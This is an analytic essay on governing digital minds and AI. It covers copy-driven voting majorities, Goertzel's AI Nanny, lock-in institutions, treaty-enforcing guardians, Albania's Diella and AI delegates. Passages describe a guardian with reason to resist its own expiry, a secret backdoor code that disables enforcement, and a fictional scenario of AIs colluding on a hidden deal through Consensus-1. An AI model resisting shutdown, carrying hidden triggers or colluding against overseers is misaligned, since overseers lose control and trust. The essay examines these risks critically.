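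Selection can operate even if every copy is exact. The example has no mutations, and an initial difference was enough. The supply of chips is a more serious limit, because exponential growth would soon exhaust it. The price of computing would then rise, and a mind could survive only if it earned enough to pay for its hardware. Copying quickly would no longer be an advantage, but selection would favor minds that work the most for the least pay, so the pressure on leisure would remain.

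A country that limited copying on its own would have fewer digital workers than its rivals and might fall behind. Bostrom therefore thought lasting control over selection would need a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could restrict copying directly, or tax the minds that did nothing but compete and subsidise the others.

### Copies at the ballot box

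Fast copying also creates a problem for democracy, long before evolution has changed what minds are like. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), by Bostrom and Carl Shulman, argues that digital minds could have very strong claims to resources and influence. They might be cheap to run, think faster than people and benefit more from each unit of resources. They could also reproduce quickly, since each copy starts as an adult, and their population could grow as much in a few years as a human population would in centuries.

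Existing institutions depend on human reproduction being slow. Most societies let people have as many children as they like and promise every child basic support. They can afford to do both because a family can have only so many children. These commitments would conflict if they were extended to digital minds. If a population of 1,000 digital minds doubled every month and the state owed each one computing time worth $1,000 a year, the annual bill would start at $1 million and reach about $16.8 trillion after two years.

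Copying also creates a problem for voting. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society has to either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production. If a country with 100 million human voters gave the vote to 1,000 digital minds, and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber the human voters within 17 months.

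| Months | Digital voters | Share of the electorate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.001% |
| 6 | 64,000 | 0.06% |
| 12 | 4.1 million | 4% |
| 14 | 16.4 million | 14% |
| 16 | 65.5 million | 40% |
| 17 | 131 million | 57% |

The copies could decide a close election after a year and would outnumber the humans after 17 months. For most of the first year, they would look like a negligible minority. Starting with fewer of them would not help much, since copies of a single enfranchised mind would outnumber the humans after 27 months, only ten months later than copies of a thousand would.

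Hardware would not necessarily rule this out. If each copy ran continuously on its own H100 chip, 131 million of them would use about as much electricity as all the homes in the United States. But the copies would not have to run between elections. If each ran for one hour on polling day, a chip could serve 24 of them, and about 5.5 million chips would be enough. In the AI 2040 scenario, the United States has the equivalent of five billion H100s by 2032, so it could run every copy all the time on less than 3 percent of its compute.

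A minimum voting age would not solve the problem either. Making copies wait 18 years to vote, as human children do, would only delay their becoming a majority. The usual reason for the age limit, that children are immature, also would not apply to a copy with all of its original's knowledge.

### Quotas, endowments and shared votes

A government could limit how fast the number of digital minds grows, make each one more expensive to create, or prevent the number of votes from growing with the number of minds. The figures below use the same 1,000 digital minds and 100 million human voters.

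| Remedy | Time until copies outnumber human voters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quota allowing 10 percent growth a year | 121 years | Someone has to find unregistered copies |
| $50,000 endowment for each new copy | About 14 years, if each mind saves $5,000 a month | A rich sponsor can pay for copies |
| All copies of a mind share its one vote | Never | Copies that have grown apart still count as one voter |

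A *quota* on copies slows the growth in AI systems' votes and welfare claims, as well as the selection for systems that copy themselves quickly. Authorities could issue permits for copies, as governments do for robots in AI 2040's Plan A. They would also have to inspect chips and data centres for hidden copies, much as they would to enforce a treaty on AI training. A country that exceeded its quota would gain workers, so each government would want proof that the others were complying.

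An *endowment* rule would require whoever makes a copy to give it enough money to live on, so that the copy doesn't start life in poverty and the state doesn't have to support it. In the table, each mind needs ten months to save for one copy, so the population doubles every ten months instead of every month. But if digital minds became more productive and saved $50,000 a month, the population would again double monthly. The rule also wouldn't stop someone from buying an election. At $50,000 each, a million additional voters would cost $50 billion, which a few very large companies could afford.

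*Shared votes* would deal with elections most directly. If a mind made 999 copies, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote, or they could choose a representative to cast the whole vote. This would remove the electoral incentive to make copies. The rule would also be the easiest to enforce, because copies would have to register to vote. It fits the purpose of elections fairly well too, since a thousand identical minds would all express the same opinion.

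But copies do not stay identical. After ten years, two copies of one mind may have different jobs, friends and politics, and each may have as much to lose from a bad government as any human voter. The law could give a copy its own vote once it had lived separately for long enough, but this would only delay the takeover. A developer could also avoid the rule by training millions of slightly different minds that were not strictly copies. The Beijing statement's broader definition, which includes new systems of similar ability, would close that loophole, but it would also group together minds that had never had anything in common.

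No single remedy is enough. Shared votes are the best short-run safeguard for elections, but they would leave the state with a rapidly growing bill, which an endowment rule could limit. Over decades, as copies developed separate lives, denying them separate votes would become harder to justify. People would then need a quota if they wanted to give each mind a full vote without quickly becoming a small minority.

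### Whether limits would wrong the minds concerned

If digital minds matter morally as much as people do, limiting their reproduction looks like a serious injustice. Governments that have limited human births have done terrible harm. Under China's one-child policy, officials forced women to have abortions and be sterilised. A rule that restricted only digital minds would also resemble laws that one group has used to keep another from gaining political power.

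Part of that harm came from the method, because a state has to interfere with someone's body to stop a human birth. It can prevent an AI system from copying itself by refusing a permit for more computing power. The original system would keep its memories, work and relationships, and it seems doubtful that a copy is wronged by never being made. The charge of discrimination is weaker if the law limits how fast anyone, human or AI, can reproduce. A limit of one new adult per parent every ten years would hardly affect humans, but a rule that in practice burdens only one group still needs a good justification.

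These replies work less well for a mind that badly wants descendants, or that regards its copies as its own continued life. Developers could avoid creating such minds, and Shulman and Bostrom recommend planning which kinds of digital mind to create. A mind that doesn't care about copying itself loses little under a quota. Making people who are content with fewer rights is somewhat uncomfortable, but it doesn't require changing an existing mind against its will.

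A harder version of the objection is that human voters may have no right to remain a majority. If digital minds outnumbered humans ten to one, each with equal interests, it would be hard to explain why humans should outvote them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the two sides' interests conflict less than this implies. They compare giving all future resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds, and giving 99.99 percent to digital minds and the rest to humans. If the future economy is large enough, 0.01 percent could make every human far richer than anyone is today, and digital minds would lose almost nothing.

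That argument is persuasive about wealth but weaker about control. A human minority with 0.01 percent of resources would keep its share only as long as the majority chose to honour the arrangement, and Kulveit and colleagues warn about this dependence. People would have good reason to settle the rules on copying before any digital mind could vote, since copies that multiplied freely could become a majority in 17 months and then reject any limit. But people would then be deciding without the consent of the minds affected, and a permanent rule could perpetuate an injustice. A fairer law would start with strict limits and require a review every few years, with digital minds represented, so that people could loosen the limits as they learned what those minds were like and whether they kept their agreements.

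## An AI guardian that enforces rules people have set

Treaties, quotas and waiting periods depend on people to enforce them. Governments may hesitate to punish a violation because the punishment would hurt them too, or a new leader may lose interest. Some researchers have therefore proposed leaving enforcement to an AI system. People would write the rules, and the AI would stop violations by companies, governments or other AI systems. The AI systems that already hold public roles have far less power than this.

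### The AI Nanny

The best-known version comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed building a system about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance worldwide, both online and in the physical world. It would also control a huge number of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and buildings. Its built-in goals would include:

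- not changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence
- helping to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- preventing technologies that would stop it from doing its job
- avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
- listening to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals
- handing control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

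An AI Nanny is meant to delay the Singularity, a period in which superhuman AI would transform the world faster than anyone could follow, until people know how to make it go well. Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technological progress, that causing mass destruction keeps getting cheaper, and that people are losing the ability to monitor who might do it. He considers a permanent ban on new technology undesirable even if it were possible. He also expects an AI Nanny to be much easier to build than an AI that can improve itself without limit and stay friendly.

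Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. But under the listed goals, control passes to another AI and never returns to people. If nobody has solved the hard problems after 200 years, Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again. In a 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel also considers a version that would prevent the Singularity forever.

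The Nanny's goals also conflict, because somebody has to build its more intelligent successor while it is in charge, and that successor would be the kind of technology it is supposed to prevent. The Nanny would have to decide which successor was acceptable. It would also have to predict what a majority would oppose, since nobody would vote. Because its robots would do most of the necessary work, people could not influence it by withholding their labour. The Nanny might prevent a catastrophe, but it would complete the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

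### One agency at the top

The Nanny would be a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) describes in *What is a Singleton?* as an agency that could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a sufficiently powerful AI would all qualify. Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, including arms races, a wasteful rush to colonise space, and evolution toward minds that nobody would want to be.

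An ordinary treaty deters cheating by threatening to restart the race. With a guardian that could block violations, a much milder threat would be enough, as Gan's model of two rival states illustrates. In the model, each state gets 2.5 from a joint pause, and a state racing alone gets 3.2. If the guardian stops 99 percent of attempts to cheat and the pause then continues, a cheat can expect 0.99 × 2.5 + 0.01 × 3.2 = 2.507, barely more than the 2.5 from complying. Even a small fine would then make cheating worse than complying, so nobody would have to bomb a data centre or destroy their own economy to enforce the pause.

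Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton, the world's one top-level agency, that maintains a few background conditions, such as security, without managing people's lives. People would hardly notice it day to day. But if it goes bad, nothing outside it can help. A badly run country today may lose a war, lose emigrants to better-run neighbours or copy what those neighbours do. None of this can happen to a singleton, because it has no neighbours, and Bostrom thinks that surveillance and mind control could make such an order permanent.

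### How AI could keep a constitution in force

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how this permanence might work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The paper argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AGI systems, that institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Governments have fallen because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technologies favoured new values, or soldiers and officials rebelled. A worldwide institution staffed by loyal AI systems would face few of these dangers.

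The guardian's founders would first have to preserve what their rules mean. A written text does this badly. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. The founders could instead discuss hundreds of difficult cases with an AI system and store that system as the official interpreter.

They would then make copies and keep them in different places. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage in a year, and the institution repairs damaged copies every year to match the majority. A single copy would last about a thousand years on average. With three copies, the majority would fail about once in 330,000 years, and with five, about once in 100 million years. This works only if the errors are independent. A flaw the founders built into the original would be in every copy, so a vote among the copies would not reveal it.

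In a hard case, the institution would start fresh copies of the interpreter, unaffected by anything that had happened since the founding. Suppose the constitution gives every person one vote, and two centuries later a million copies of one digital mind ask to register. Several interpreters would each get a different summary of the case, with the arguments in a different order. If they agreed, their answer would become the ruling. If the answer depended on the order of the arguments, a cautious institution would choose the option that seemed least likely to be disastrous, perhaps leaving the electoral roll unchanged.

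Other AI systems would carry out the rulings. The institution would test these systems in simulated crises, inspect their internal computations and frequently reset them to a state it had already tested. Systems that needed long experience to do their work would have supervisors less exposed to whatever might have changed those systems.

Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that chips with at least the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. Renting that much computing power to watch each of the world's eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's annual economic output. Computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and at those rates the same surveillance would cost between $2.3 trillion and $117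 trillion a year after ten years. But they think the institution would probably need much less surveillance than this, aimed at weapons of mass destruction, rival institutions and unauthorised space travel.

They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure that AI systems would keep their original goals while learning about a changing world. An institution that feared such drift could ban certain philosophical questions, or even halt technological progress, to prevent unfamiliar cases from arising. These measures would make a constitution last, but would also prevent people from discovering that the constitution was wrong.

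### A treaty guardian that both sides have inspected

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* outlines much the same method. The United States and China could try it with a single treaty, such as one capping training runs. Their engineers would train the guardian together. Each side would then test its own copy in private, including in simulated disputes where the guardian ought to rule against that side. Both would record a digital fingerprint of the approved version so that either could check that nobody had replaced it.

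The fingerprint would prove that the guardian was the system they had tested, but not that it would always enforce the rules. Someone might have trained it to ignore violations whenever it received a secret code. If the code had 128 random bits, a tester checking a trillion codes a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that tests cannot cover every input, and they rely on future tools for reading an AI system's internal computations. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists proving to another country what an AI system will do as an unsolved research problem.

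*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, describes another way the inspection could fail. Three rival AI systems design a guardian called Consensus-1 to enforce an arms-control treaty. It runs on new chips that can run nothing else, and governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI compute until factories have made enough of them. But the three systems also build into Consensus-1 a deal that leaves humanity a quarter of outer space and divides the rest among the three of them. The White House knows about the deal and accepts it, but China's leaders never hear of it.

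This is fiction, but it identifies a real difficulty. If a guardian is too complicated for human engineers to understand, each government will have to ask its own AI to inspect it. The AI inspectors may share interests that neither government has.

Recent proposals are more modest. *Treaty-Following AI*, by Maas and Olasunkanmi, proposes that each state deploy AI agents that obey orders unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for a relevant provision, interpret it, consult an arbitral body's rulings if the text was unclear, and estimate the chance of a breach. It would refuse if that chance was higher than the treaty allowed. The proposal adapts law-following AI (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*) from national law to treaties.

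The case for an AI guardian starts from the damage that AI agents could do if they followed orders even when those orders were illegal. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that such agents would make it harder for states to make credible promises about what they will do once they have AGI. A human official may refuse an illegal order, leak it to the press or fear prosecution. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that an AI agent may do none of these things, and cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

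AI's legal skills look promising but uneven. Anonymous AI-written submissions to a leading international-law competition in 2025 received average to superior scores, but the judges found their substantive analysis weak. In another experiment, models correctly described how lawyers identify customary international law but had not used that method to reach their own answers. An arbitral body that relied on an agent's explanation could therefore approve reasoning that the agent had not used to reach its decision.

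Chips could also enforce some rules themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a secure device to each AI chip to check the chip's work and block prohibited uses without revealing a country's secrets. Rival powers, which would struggle to agree on a neutral inspector, could use the device instead, but its casing would have to resist tampering by a determined government.

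| Version | What it controls | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | Surveillance, robots and infrastructure worldwide | Nobody is able to correct it |
| Treaty guardian such as Consensus-1 | Most of the world's AI chips | Governments have to shut down most of their computing |
| Treaty-following agents | The AI agents a state chooses to include | The state does prohibited work with other agents or with people |
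| Secure devices on chips | What particular chips may run | One side breaks its locks while its rival's chips stay locked |

Because of the last risk, stronger enforcement can make an agreement less stable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the first side to abandon an agreement may gain less if the agreement only verifies compliance. Either side could leave suddenly, but the other could respond just as fast. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly defeated its locks could race alone while the other side's chips stay locked. The honest side would therefore need a quick way to unlock its own chips once it had evidence of cheating.

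### Whether it would need alignment first

According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making any superhuman AI safe. Goertzel replies that the Nanny would be only slightly superhuman and would not redesign itself, so its makers could avoid the hardest problem, keeping goals fixed through radical self-improvement. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that human-level AI would be enough to run a lasting institution, and that an AI enforcing a weapons ban could misjudge minor cases as long as it stopped every serious one.

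Goertzel's reply was more convincing in 2011. He assumed that engineers would write the system's goals explicitly, and conceded that the task might be harder if they barely understood how the system worked. Developers barely understand how today's leading models work. They train the models, then try to find out what the models have learned, and still cannot guarantee how the models will behave.

A guardian also could not stop the race while researchers were still building it. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a dominant institution could take as long as it needed to study its AI systems, because it could stop anyone else from deploying dangerous ones. But the institution would not be dominant until it had AI systems it could trust. Someone would have to stop the race by other means until then, so a slowdown agreed by governments would still be needed, even if a guardian could later take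 over from it.

### Who could overrule it

If people cannot overrule the guardian, they arguably do not control it. Defenders can answer that constitutions already limit what majorities can do, and that people who chose the rules still govern through them. The guardian could also leave everything outside its rules to ordinary politics. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could make revolution impossible and still let people change the institution by voting.

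But a vote would then matter only because the AI's goals included respecting the result. *The Enlightened Absolutists* argues that the English settlement of 1688–89 lasted because Parliament controlled money the Crown needed, which gave the king a reason to comply. By contrast, Frederick the Great of Prussia favoured religious tolerance out of personal conviction, and a ruler's good convictions may not outlast the ruler. An AI guardian might never die, but people would still depend on its convictions unless they controlled something it needed, such as its chips or electricity.

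Letting people overrule the guardian creates the opposite danger, because whoever holds the override could use it to rule everyone else. Goertzel considered the possibility that the developers would keep a secret password, but argued that they would have good reason not to create one, since others might torture them to get it. That risk might deter a few programmers, but it is unlikely to deter a government. Goertzel's other suggestion, an open and international development process, is better, though it would not settle who holds the override afterwards.

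Dividing the override among several holders would reduce both dangers, but the number of votes required matters a lot. Suppose each of five holders has an independent 10 percent chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to misuse the guardian.

| Votes needed to overrule | Chance that corrupt holders can overrule | Chance that they can block the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
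| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A sensible constitution would use different thresholds for different decisions. Three votes could be enough to switch the guardian off, while increasing its powers could require all five. Corrupt holders could then rarely expand its powers, though they could often block an expansion, which would do little harm. If three holders were close allies, however, their votes would not be independent, and the real risks would be much higher than those in the table. Human enforcement bodies can concentrate power in the same way.

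The guardian's work could also be divided, with one AI system monitoring, a human court interpreting the rules, and a second AI system enforcing them only on the court's orders. This would be slower than using a single AI, and the court might need days to decide a case in which an AI system was copying itself every hour. The orders-only rule could therefore have an exception that lets the enforcing system freeze a suspect's chips for a week without an order while the court considers the evidence.

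### Wrong rules and expiry dates

Goertzel also imagined a critic asking what would happen if someone discovered a fatal flaw just after the Nanny took charge, when nobody could undo the mistake, and he offered only "Oops" in reply.

Finnveden and colleagues defend some permanence, suggesting that people might want to make basic human rights last and that some stability may be needed to stop anyone from imposing worse values forever. They think an institution could plausibly do good if it resisted every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. This seems right in principle, but the founders would have to choose the endorsed sources, and they could get that wrong too.

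The United States Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and made that clause immune to amendment until the same year. Congress banned the trade as soon as the protection expired. If an AI guardian had enforced the clause with no end date, later generations could not have removed it, even if they had unanimously agreed that it was monstrous.

An expiry date would work only if the guardian allowed itself to expire. A system whose goal is to enforce a treaty has a reason to stay on, because it cannot enforce anything once it is off. Goertzel argued that the drive for power applies to AI systems competing with equals, and the Nanny would have no equals. But its reason to stay on does not depend on having rivals. It would be safer to build the expiry date into the hardware, so that the guardian's chips stopped working unless both governments renewed a licence.

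Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place indefinitely, whereas a ten-year licence would let either country end them by refusing to renew it. That would limit how long a bad rule could last, but both sides might spend the ninth year preparing to race. They could reduce this danger by voting several years before the licence ran out and agreeing that human inspectors would take over if the vote failed.

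How long a rule should last depends on what it covers. A ban on weapons that could kill everyone might reasonably last for decades, since people will probably still want to survive. Rules about which minds may vote, or how many copies of themselves they may make, should expire much sooner, because people still know very little about the minds they would be governing.

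## AI systems in public office and as citizens' delegates

A guardian would enforce rules that people had already written. AI can also take part in making decisions. Albania has tried giving an AI a public office, Google DeepMind has tested AI that helps a group agree on a position, and AI delegates for citizens exist mostly in experiments. In each case, people keep control only if they can understand a result, contest it and reverse it.

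### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as a member of the new cabinet. Diella was to manage and award all public tenders for government contracts, according to Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025). Rama promised that tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Corruption is a serious problem in Albania, where prosecutors have brought corruption cases against 30 former high officials, according to figures cited in Brojka's *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (2026).

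Diella, Albania's virtual minister, started in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's online services portal. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reports that the actor Anila Bisha, who had licensed her face and voice for that assistant, sued for €1 million after seeing them used for the minister. Five months after its appointment, Diella was technically still a chatbot, and an IT expert told Shehu there was no public evidence that it made decisions autonomously.

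The plan has also become less ambitious. In a speech published by the Albanian Government, Rama said that Diella would collect and process the information for each tender, but a human commission would still make the final decision. Every step would leave a record, and anyone could review the process manually. According to another government page, Diella will take bidders' data from more than 40 public registries, so companies would no longer have to collect certificates and officials could not alter them.

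That would remove one opportunity for corruption, but the commission would depend on the accuracy of the file it received. Suppose the tax registry still lists a debt that a company has paid. Diella marks the company as ineligible, and the commission chooses among the others. People make the final decision, but they don't consider that company. The company could contest the result only if it could see the data and had time to correct it.

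### What the Constitutional Court decided

Critics doubted from the start that Diella could be a minister. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW in October 2025 that, under the constitution, a minister must be a physical person who is accountable to citizens. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament then asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of two presidential decrees from September 2025 that made Rama responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister. They argued that this created a new ministerial structure without a legal basis.

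The court rejected the request by majority vote on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reprints the announcement, which gives three reasons:

- The court can review general rules, but the decrees only gave an instruction to one person, the prime minister.
- It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but these members were not a party to such a dispute.
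- It can review whether someone may hold a constitutional office, but Diella does not hold one.

In its full reasoning, published in November, the court described Diella as an AI platform and not an official, according to JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026). The decrees therefore remain in force, Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports, but the "minister" they mention has no legal powers.

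The court also held that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. This is probably the most useful part of the ruling, because if Diella awarded a contract without a human decision, a losing bidder could now argue that nobody with legal authority had awarded it. Responsibility stays with Rama and the commission. But the court did not decide whether a prime minister may give a chatbot a minister's title, and it is unclear who would have standing to ask it to.

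### Whether Diella has reduced corruption

There is no good evidence yet that Diella has changed who wins contracts. Rama cites a report by SIGMA, a joint programme of the European Union and the OECD, that ranked Albania's procurement system first in the Western Balkans. That ranking covers the whole system, which Albania has been reforming for years, so it is weak evidence of Diella's effect. Comparing similar tenders with and without Diella would provide better evidence, for example by counting how many attracted only one bidder. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, August 2026) reported that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

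The same article describes the charges against the director and deputy director of the agency that developed Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Prosecutors had not indicted anyone by mid-August, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. But an incorruptible algorithm is not much use if the people at the agency that runs it are corrupt, because they can choose its data, change its instructions or switch off its records.

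Brojka also warns that a model trained on past tenders may learn to favour companies that won them through bribery. It would then repeat the old corruption and make it look objective. An audit would have to examine the training data as well as the model's decisions, but when DW reported on Diella's first weeks, the government had published no details of the data, code or human supervision.

Bidders can appeal only if it is safe to do so, and better software would not protect them from violence or threats. According to IntelliNews, prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to stop appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

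So far, Diella looks more like a spokesperson than a minister. JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reports that the government used the avatar in November 2026 to present a reform that centralises procurement. The government could withdraw the avatar now with little effect on how the state works. Withdrawing it would have a greater effect if officials stopped learning how to run tenders without it.

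### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help people decide without holding any office. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system that drafts a statement for a group to endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion.

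Suppose five people are discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each writes an opinion in private. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose the winning statement. The participants write criticisms of it, the system produces revised statements, and the participants choose between them.

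The research involved 5,734 people. In one experiment with 439 participants, a human mediator also wrote statements based on the same opinions. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time and rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the process. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population.

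A 56 percent preference is a modest lead, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiment does not show that the system would beat a professional. But AI did a useful part of the job quickly, and there are too few professional mediators to work with thousands of small groups. Tessler and colleagues also found that successful statements included dissenting views while still respecting the majority's, so the system did not win approval by ignoring the minority.

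The harder criticism is that participants never talk to one another. In a conversation, a person can ask an opponent why they hold a view, and may discover that one of them relied on a false claim. The Habermas Machine does not check facts or keep people on the topic. Agreement on a text can also hide disagreement about what to do. All five people in a group might endorse "young people deserve a stronger voice" and still split three to two on the voting age.

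People may also be reluctant to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found that they were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be of lower quality. If people who distrust AI stay away, any agreement the others reach will represent the public less well.

Participants in the Habermas Machine can easily contest its result by criticising the draft and rejecting the final text. They have less control over the question, which someone else sets, and none over the internal ranking, in which the second model briefly votes on each person's behalf by guessing what that person would prefer. An AI delegate would do the same but might not bring the result back for a vote.

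### How an AI delegate would work

A delegate would first have to learn a person's views. It could interview them, read what they had written and ask them to choose between realistic alternatives. Asking a resident whether they would give up Sunday library hours for a night bus reveals more about their priorities than asking whether they support better buses. The delegate could then predict the resident's answers to new questions and ask them about those it was least sure of.

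Next, the delegate would negotiate within limits. Suppose the resident wants the night bus and will pay up to €40 a year in extra tax, while other delegates want longer library hours or no tax increase at all. The delegates settle on a weekend-only bus, a €25 tax increase and unchanged library hours. The resident's delegate should conceal the €40 limit while bargaining, because if opponents knew it, they would ask for the full amount.

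Finally, the delegate would report what it had won, what it had given up and where it had guessed. The resident might have a week to reject the deal. This protects individuals, but if 10 percent of residents withdrew from every deal, few deals would last. A city could instead let residents give their delegates new instructions before a final vote, or hold a referendum if enough residents objected.

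Negotiation would also favour people with better delegates. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents bargain for buyers and sellers. Different models got significantly different results for their users, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. If delegates negotiated laws, a wealthy citizen with a stronger model could gain influence even if everyone still had one vote. A public service offering everyone the same model would reduce this inequality, but it would also make all the delegates more likely to make the same mistakes.

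### How faithfully models represent people

A delegate's accuracy depends heavily on the question and on how much the delegate knows about the person. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model reproduced their answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The participants' own consistency is a fairer standard than 100 percent because people don't always answer the same question the same way.

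Later results were less encouraging. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng et al., 2025) compared AI versions of members of an American survey panel with the real people in 19 studies. The AI versions were about 75 percent accurate, but a model given only a person's demographic details, such as age and sex, was equally accurate. The additional personal information helped the models predict how people differed from one another, but the correlation between the AI versions' answers and the real ones was still only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match.

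The AI versions were also less accurate on political questions than on social ones, and more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Delegates like these would best represent the people whom politics already tends to serve well. Newer models may do better, but an average accuracy score would not show whether these differences had disappeared.

### When delegates share a bias

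Whether an AI delegate that is right 95 percent of the time is accurate enough to vote depends on which way the errors go. Suppose 1,000 people vote through such delegates on a proposal that 520 support and 480 oppose, and 50 delegates cast the wrong vote. If all 50 represent supporters, the proposal fails by 530 votes to 470.

| How the 50 errors fall | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
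| 26 supporters and 24 opponents misread | 518 | 482 | Passes |
| 36 supporters and 14 opponents misread | 498 | 502 | Fails |
| 50 supporters misread | 470 | 530 | Fails |

The first row shows the average result of independent errors. These errors mostly cancel out and would reverse this vote only about once in 200 times. But if the delegates share a bias, for example because they all run on a model that underestimates how much tax people will accept, the errors accumulate on one side. The result changes once 36 of the 50 errors go the same way.

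A larger electorate reduces the effect of random errors but not of shared ones. If delegates are 95 percent accurate and all their errors favour one side, those errors can reverse any majority smaller than 55 percent, however many people vote. Many important votes are closer than that, including Britain's 51.9 percent vote to leave the European Union.

Using several companies' models would help, though probably less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so their delegates may misread the same people.

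Auditors could look for a shared bias by asking a random sample of voters what they had wanted. At a 5 percent error rate, they would find about five errors among 100 voters. It would be suspicious if all five favoured the same side, but chance alone would produce that result about 6 percent of the time. With 200 voters, chance would put all ten errors on the same side only about 0.2 percent of the time. An auditor who reported only the error rate would find 5 percent in both cases and approve the system.

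An election authority could also refuse to accept close results. If delegates are 95 percent accurate, any outcome between 45 and 55 percent might be wrong, so people would have to vote themselves. This would keep human voters in charge of the closest decisions while sparing them many others. But it relies on an honest estimate of accuracy, and a company selling delegates would have a reason to exaggerate how accurate they are.

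### How AI could strengthen democratic control

Comparing AI delegates with fully informed citizens is somewhat unfair, because most people don't have time to follow most decisions. If a city held 200 consultations a year and each took an hour to answer, a resident would need five working weeks to answer them all. In practice, nearly everyone ignores nearly all consultations, and organised interests get more say because they can pay someone to take part.

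An AI delegate that read 200 proposals and told a resident which five affected them would increase the resident's influence even if it never cast a vote. It could also explain a budget in plain language, find the rule an official had broken and draft an appeal. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI Voting*, simulated hundreds of real elections and found that AI representation could make results fairer for people who would otherwise abstain, particularly with voting methods designed to give minorities a proportionate share. The study used early models with significant inconsistencies, so the result is only suggestive.

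AI can also help citizens monitor officials. Brojka describes an early-warning system for potentially corrupt tenders that citizens and academics built in Spain, and a Brazilian government system called Alice that looks for fraud in real time. These systems flag contracts for a person to investigate, so a mistake wastes some of an investigator's time, whereas a mistake by a system that awards contracts can make an honest company lose its business. Albania could have got much of the benefit it wanted from Diella this way, without giving it the title of minister.

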